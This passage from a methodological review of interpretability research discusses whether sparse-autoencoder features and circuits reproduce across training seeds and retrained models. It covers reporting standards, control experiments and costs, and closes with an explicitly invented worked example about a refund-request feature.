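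Retrained models can also develop the same component at about the same point in training but in different layers. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied "1-back" heads, which attend to the immediately preceding token, in nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes. At 16 points in training, Trott measured the strongest 1-back attention of any head. This maximum rose at around 1,000 training steps in all the models, after about 2 billion tokens. The curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. The heads' positions were less consistent. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 in some seeds and in layer 4 in others.

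High correlations are easy to get here because any two curves that stay flat and then rise at about the same time will correlate strongly. The common onset is better evidence, although the checkpoints are too widely spaced to date it precisely. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to predictions.

Trott lists five ways in which components of two models can correspond, namely in function, timing of development, position, interactions with other components, and the geometry of their weights or activations. Anyone claiming that two models have "the same" circuit should specify which of these they mean. *What, Where, and How* (2026) found circuits for the same concepts in two code models, but in different layers and built up differently. With only two models, the researchers could not tell whether the architecture, the training data or the starting weights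 caused the differences.

### One induction finding at several levels

A small experiment on Gemma 2 2B shows how a finding can hold up at one level and fail at another. It studied induction, in which a model that has seen A followed by B predicts B when A appears again. A researcher working alone trained a TopK SAE with 16,384 features on layer 12 and ranked the features by how much more active they were on induction sequences than on control text. Removing the top 50 features lowered the model's accuracy on induction sequences by 10.1 percentage points, while removing 50 random features lowered it by less than one point.

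The researcher then repeated the experiment with two more SAE seeds, and accuracy fell by 18.8 and 12.2 points. All three runs support the claim that a small set of features carries part of the model's induction ability. The size of the effect is much less certain. The average drop is 13.7 points, but with three runs the 95% confidence interval is about 2 to 25 points.

The top features had different index numbers in each run, as expected with new seeds, but the top five always included a feature described as marking the second occurrence of a recently seen word or token. This supports the claim that this kind of feature recurs. The researcher did not compare the features' directions, so the experiment leaves open whether any particular direction recurs.

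A more specific claim failed without retraining. In the first SAE, setting one attention head's output to zero reduced the top induction feature's activity by 57%, which suggested a simple circuit from that head to the feature. But when the researcher replaced the head's output with its average, the feature's activity rose by 7%. A head's output is never exactly zero in training, so the large drop may have been a reaction to an unnatural input. Repeating the test on SAEs trained with other seeds would not have revealed this problem if the researcher had set the head's output to zero each time.

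### Matching the repetition to the claim

How a finding should be repeated depends on what the claim is meant to cover. Each row of the table covers more than the row above it and also requires any earlier checks that apply.

| Claim | What to vary |
|---|---|
| This circuit produces the behaviour on prompts of this kind in this model | Sample of prompts, search settings, method of removing components |
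| SAEs trained on this model tend to find this feature | SAE seed and training data |
| Models with this design and training data tend to develop this component | Starting weights and data order of the model |
| Language models in general develop this component | Architecture, size and training data of the model |

A claim about one deployed model doesn't have to hold in retrained models. If a company monitors its model by watching a particular circuit, it needs to know that the circuit works in that model on new inputs. But further training changes the model, so the company has to test the circuit again after every update.

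A claim about how such models work in general does need evidence from retrained models, because a hundred bootstrap samples from GPT-2 are evidence about only one model. Trott compares this to the difference between describing one person and drawing conclusions about people. In a medical example from Bali and colleagues, a circuit found in a model trained on data about a disease may reflect how the disease works, or it may be an accident of the starting weights. Finding the circuit again in retrained models would make the second explanation less likely, although all the models could have learned the same bias from the data.

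Comparing circuits across retrained models is useful only if the circuit search is reliable. Suppose researchers match the heads of two retrained models and find that their circuits have a Jaccard index of 0.5. If circuits from repeated searches in one model have an index of only 0.56, most of the difference between the models could come from the search. Researchers need to run several searches in each model to separate the effect of the search from the effect of retraining.

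The number of models limits the conclusion, just as the number of SAE runs does. Trott looked for 1-back heads because earlier work had described them, so all nine seeds of each size count as fresh tests. Finding these heads in all nine would show, with 95% confidence, that at least 72% of training runs produce them. Such evidence comes mostly from small models because developers rarely release several training runs of the same large model.

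## What to report before calling a feature real

Researchers can train several SAEs and still give no evidence that any particular feature recurs, because they may use the extra runs only to put error bars on scores for whole SAEs. There seems to be no published count of interpretability papers that use more than one seed. Song and colleagues call instability between runs a significant and often under-reported issue.

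### What papers report now

Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, changed the encoder so that a feature's score depends mostly on the direction of the activation vector. An ordinary encoder gives a longer vector a higher score even if it points the same way. They trained SAEs of each type on Qwen3-8B with three seeds and tested how well the single best feature detects a labelled concept. Accuracy rose from 0.667 ± 0.003 to 0.813 ± 0.013 (± is the standard deviation between seeds). The gain is much larger than the variation between seeds, so the new encoder clearly does better on this test.

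The same average score could come from different features in each run. Naihin and Stambler used one representative seed for their closer analyses. They matched features between the two types of SAE and attributed most of the gain to features that the standard encoder never learns. But two standard SAEs with different seeds would also have many unmatched features, so the comparison needs that number as a baseline. Seed variation is less likely to explain why the standard encoder's unmatched features were 22 times as active on the longest quarter of vectors as on the shortest, compared with 4.7 times for the new encoder.

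*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that a small error bar on reconstruction doesn't mean the features reproduce across seeds. In one control condition on a vision model, the unexplained share of the variance was 0.01312, with a standard deviation of 0.00009 across seeds. But the median feature's best match in another run had a cosine similarity of 0.39, and only 28.5% of active features had a match above 0.7. The two matching figures are averages over six comparisons, because the study compared three runs in pairs and matched each pair in both directions.

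Error bars on agreement can also mislead. For TopK SAEs in one setting on DINOv2, *Beyond SAEs* reports a mean matched cosine of 0.90 ± 0.00. The zero means every pair of runs had about the same average agreement, but individual features may still differ greatly. In the language-model SAEs of Song and colleagues, cosines had a standard deviation of about 0.2 even among features of similar frequency.

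Some of the variation in SAE benchmark scores comes from the evaluation itself. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin repeated the SAEBench benchmarks on a fixed SAE, changing only the evaluation seed. Two of the metrics were so unreliable at their standard settings that Chanin advises against using them to evaluate SAEs. In circuit research, "seed" can also refer to the choice of prompts. By default, *F02 — Seed Variance*, a guide to evaluating circuits, repeats an evaluation with 20 prompt samples. It treats a standard deviation below 2% of the mean as negligible and one above 8% as a sign that the samples are too small.

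*PhysSAE* reports agreement between features alongside a chance value. Decoder directions from different seeds had a mean matched cosine of 0.265–0.270, compared with 0.255 for random dictionaries, so the directions did not reproduce. Activations agreed much better, with an average correlation of 0.81–0.86 between a feature and its best match in another run. *PhysSAE* therefore interprets features by where they are active.

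A report should also give the activation correlation expected by chance, which may be high because each feature had 512 candidate matches and the layer's activity had an effective rank of only 2.7 to 5.5. The correlations were just as high, at 0.82 and 0.84, for the two sets of networks that failed to solve their equations.

*PhysSAE* also preregistered its main claims. Before training networks on three new equations, the researchers wrote their predictions, thresholds and scoring rules into the analysis code and stored a timestamped record of it. All five predictions held. They concerned what the networks represent, not whether SAE features recur, but researchers could apply the same procedure to features by naming the feature, matching rule and threshold before training new runs.

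Claims that a feature has changed need a different control. Researchers often study fine-tuning by training an SAE at each checkpoint, starting from the previous SAE, and tracking how the features move. But retraining moves the features even if the model stays the same. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, the data release for an anonymous paper, measures this movement by retraining the SAE in the same way on activations from the unchanged model. If a feature's cosine with its earlier version were 0.80 after a fine-tuning step and 0.82 after such a null step, retraining would account for nearly all of the apparent change.

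The release includes null steps with many seeds, but it states that only the SAE training was repeated, not the fine-tuning, so it can't show whether another fine-tuning run would change the same features.

Under a conference checklist reproduced in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), authors should state which sources of variation their error bars cover, such as initialisation or the train/test split, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. Naming the sources would clarify what "different seeds" means, but a paper could meet the requirement with error bars on reconstruction alone.

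### What public SAE releases provide

Many researchers use SAEs that someone else trained, so they can check whether a feature appears in a second run only if the release includes one. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares five public releases by language model, training data and position in the network, but not by number of seeds.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) lists 544 SAEs covering every layer of seven Qwen models, with no second seed for any of them. But for five of the models, each layer has two SAEs of the same width, one with 50 active features per token and one with 100. Comparing these two is a rough substitute for comparing seeds. In Peng and colleagues' widest SAEs, changing the number of active features lowered the matched fraction only slightly more than changing the seed alone.

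*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models. The release includes extra seeds for only one combination of width and sparsity, on four selected layers of each model. Users could easily miss these seeds. The model card for *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* recommends particular widths and sparsity levels but doesn't mention them.

The release also has SAEs for the instruction-tuned models, but these are not independent runs, because their training started from the SAEs for the original models. McDougall and colleagues also started their multi-layer SAEs from single-layer ones. They found that the decoder directions stayed fairly similar to their starting values throughout training, and they take this as a sign that the starting features were good approximations. The directions may also have stayed similar simply because training started from them.

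Publishing the starting weights would help users tell these explanations apart. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), a study on synthetic data, released its preregistration and its initial and final checkpoints. With both checkpoints, anyone can check whether two runs started from the same weights and measure how far each feature moved.

### Published recommendations

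Song and colleagues want papers to routinely report a consistency score such as PW-MCC, ideally broken down by how often features are active. They argue that consistent features would also save work, because researchers could reuse explanations for a new SAE instead of rewriting them. They add that when the training data is private, outsiders can't check an SAE against it, so a feature that recurs across runs is more credible than one from a single run.

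The breakdown by frequency gives a useful base rate, but frequency is too weak a predictor to replace checking the feature a paper is about.

*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* recommends reporting four things together: reconstruction, decoder matching relative to a random null, agreement of activations on new data, and a check against known features or a downstream task. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting only feature stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss, and acknowledge that the extra runs take more compute. *PhysSAE* also recommends comparing every statistic with its value on untrained networks and on networks trained for other tasks.

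Finding a feature again in another SAE run doesn't show that the network uses it, which is why the downstream check matters. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* trained SAEs on a network that forecasts the volatility implied by option prices. Five families of concepts were stable across seeds. But when the researchers intervened on the features and compared the effects with random controls, only one family had a clear effect on the forecasts by itself. That family concerned moneyness, which is how an option's strike price compares with the current market price of the underlying asset.

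Control experiments also need to be repeated. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) compares removing selected attention heads with removing random ones, drawn first with one seed and then with eight more. On the language model OLMo 1B, the control results varied by only about one percentage point, but on Pythia 1B a large effect depended mostly on the seed. The paper recommends at least five seeds when a control has a large or unexpected effect, and considers one adequate otherwise. This rule can fail if the first draw happens to give a small effect. Drawing more random heads takes far less compute than training another SAE, so there is little reason to use only one seed.

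### Does a useful feature have to recur?

Song and colleagues accept that features from a single run are useful for exploration, but argue that sufficient stability "must be quantitatively defined and verified" for claims about causes, safety or the model's basic units. They add that a circuit is hard to validate if the features it is built from change from run to run.

Song and colleagues attribute the opposing view to Paulo and Belrose, among others, who treat SAE features as a practical decomposition of a model's activations, not a unique list of its parts. *Qwen-Scope* gives examples of practical use. In one, a Qwen model mixed some Chinese text into its answer to an English prompt. The researchers ranked the SAE's features by how active they were on the answer, found one for Chinese, and suppressed it, which removed the Chinese text. *Qwen-Scope* also uses SAE features to classify toxic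 text and generate new examples for safety training.

A second SAE would add little to claims like these. A developer who wants to stop the unwanted Chinese output can test the fix on new prompts with the same SAE. If another training run splits the feature into three, the original fix still works just as well. The developer does need to compare the fix with simpler methods and with features chosen at random.

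Success on a task isn't evidence that the feature is a unit of the model, because a direction can be good enough for an edit even if the model itself doesn't use it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that SAEs whose directions stayed near random starting points did about as well on targeted edits as fully trained ones.

The two positions conflict less once the claims are specific. "Subtracting this vector makes the model offer fewer refunds" is a causal claim about one known vector, and a single SAE and a well-controlled experiment can establish it. Song and colleagues ask for too much here. "The model offers refunds because of this feature" implies that this direction is a natural unit of the computation. If other runs produce different directions that work equally well, the evidence doesn't support one over the others.

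Safety claims differ in the same way. A feature that detects deceptive answers can be a useful monitor if it works on new examples, whether or not it recurs across seeds. But if a developer finds no feature for deception and infers that the model doesn't represent it, that inference requires a nearly complete set of features. Paulo and Belrose concluded that any single run probably misses some interpretable features. More seeds make the inference safer, although all the runs could still miss the same feature.

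### Keeping the cost down

The resources needed for extra runs are a real obstacle for large SAEs. Producing the SAEs in Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* release involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, so training each one five times would be hard to justify. But most papers make claims about a few features in one layer, and small studies can often run a full check. All the experiments in *PhysSAE*, including three SAE seeds per network, took about three and a half hours on one graphics card. Even a very small SAE needs more than one repetition. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, one pair of runs of the 15-feature SAE matched on only 80% of the features, well below the average over all pairs.

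Researchers can also train several SAEs on the same batches at the same time, so that the language model needs to process each batch only once. The runs then differ only in their starting weights, which is still enough to test whether a feature depends on those weights.

Shorter replicate runs take even less compute, but their results are harder to interpret because features can take much longer to settle than reconstruction does, as *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* found. Finding the named feature in a short replicate that started from new weights is good evidence that the feature recurs, but a missing feature may just need more training.

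Checking only the named feature reduces the analysis but not the training. The SAE still has to learn all its features, because what each one learns from the activations depends on the others. Finding the best match for one feature among 16,384 takes 16,384 cosine calculations, compared with 268 million for the whole dictionary. The much slower tests of activation and removal then involve only one feature per run.

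Researchers can also train the replicates one at a time and drop a claim of high stability when the feature fails to reappear. A feature with a reappearance probability of 0.25 has only a 6% chance of matching in both of the first two new runs, so two runs are usually enough to reject the claim. A feature that matches in all of the first five probably reappears in more than half of all runs.

Pooling released SAEs requires no training. The extra seeds in Gemma Scope 2 are the best option if they cover the feature's layer and SAE setting. Comparing SAEs with other widths or sparsity levels is a harder test, so a match is encouraging, but a failure is hard to interpret. In either case, researchers should first compare the index numbers of matched features to rule out shared starting weights.

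### What "70% of features matched at 0.7" leaves out

Suppose a paper describes a feature for customers' refund requests and, as evidence that the feature is stable, reports that "70% of features matched at 0.7". The most important thing it leaves out is whether the refund feature was among the 70%. If half the features are common and half are rare, the 70% could be the average of a 90% match rate for common features and a 50% rate for rare ones. The refund feature's own chance of matching could be higher or lower than either rate.

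The sentence also omits the number of live features and how close the matches are. If the dictionary has 16,384 live features, 70% is about 11,500, but if a penalty has left only 1,500 alive, 70% is 1,050. If all the matches have cosines between 0.70 and 0.75, a slightly stricter threshold would reduce the figure to zero. The other 30% might be missing from the second run, split into several features, or present as different directions in the same subspace.

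A reader would also need to know how the paper paired the features, whether it compared encoders, and how many matches to expect by chance. "Matched" might refer to two runs or to every run in a set of ten. The runs might have shared starting weights or data. The reader also couldn't tell from the sentence whether matched features are active on the same text or affect the model in the same way.

### A worked report

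The table gives a fuller report on the refund feature. The feature, the model and all the numbers are invented.

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Feature | Active mainly on refund requests; the best of 16,384 features at separating them from other complaints |
| SAE | TopK with 64 active features per token, on a layer with 2,048 dimensions; explained variance of 0.87–0.88 in every run |
| Runs | One anchor run and nine fresh runs, trained after the researchers had chosen the feature |
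| What varied | Starting weights and data order; the model, layer, texts and training recipe stayed the same |
| Matching rule | Nearest neighbour in each fresh run, by signed cosine of decoder directions |
| Best cosine in each fresh run | 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.91, 0.88, 0.78, 0.41 |
| Runs with a match at 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 | 8, 8, 7 and 6 of 9 |
| Best cosine expected by chance | 0.09 for evenly spread directions; 0.22 for random directions with the same covariance as the decoder |
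| Closest other feature in the anchor run | Cosine of 0.46 |
| Reappearance probability at 0.7 | 0.89, with a 95% interval of 0.52 to 0.997 |
| Features of similar frequency | 68% matched at 0.7 on average |
| Activation agreement on new text | Overlap of 0.68–0.84 in the six runs with a cosine above 0.9; 0.55 and 0.31 in the other two matches |
| Effect of removal | Refund offers fall from 62% to 41% of replies to 500 new prompts; they stay at 60–63% after removing any of ten equally active features |
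| Same effect in the fresh runs | Six of nine counterparts pass Li's output test |

The individual cosines show that the threshold matters little for most runs. In the run that failed to match, the nearest neighbour has a cosine of 0.41 with the refund feature. That is well above both chance values, but a different feature in the anchor run has a higher cosine of 0.46. The nearest neighbour is therefore probably a related feature rather than a poor copy of the refund feature.

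The overlap is the Jaccard index of the tokens on which the two features are active. If the original feature is active on 1,000 tokens, its match on 1,100, and both on 850, the overlap is 850/1,250, or 0.68. Nelson and colleagues report this measure along with the difference in activation strength. Measuring activations directly also reduces the need for a separate encoder threshold.

The last row weakens the claim because only six of the nine runs contain a feature with nearly the same effect, while eight contain a similar direction. The estimated fraction of runs with such a feature is 0.67, with a 95% interval of 0.30 to 0.93. The invented evidence is enough to conclude that the direction returns in most runs, but not that a feature with nearly the same effect does.

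### Wording the claim

The table gives claims that fit three levels of evidence, to replace an overconfident summary of this example such as "The model has a refund-request feature that makes it offer refunds." The last row assumes a larger invented experiment.

| Evidence | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| One SAE and a removal test on new prompts | "One SAE has a feature that is active mainly on refund requests. Removing it lowers refund offers from 62% to 41%, while removing equally active features has almost no effect." |
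| The worked report | "SAEs trained on this layer from new starting weights usually have a feature in a similar direction (eight of nine runs). In six of the nine, removing it has nearly the same effect." |
| 59 fresh runs, each on a new sample of text, all with a counterpart that passes the output test | "On text of this kind, at least 95% of training runs find a refund-request feature with nearly the same effect (95% confidence)." |

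Even the last claim describes only what SAEs find in the model. All 59 SAEs could treat two features that always occur together as one, so showing that the model itself has a single refund feature would also require evidence from another method. "Makes it offer refunds" is too strong at every level, because the model still offers a refund in 41% of its replies after the feature is removed.
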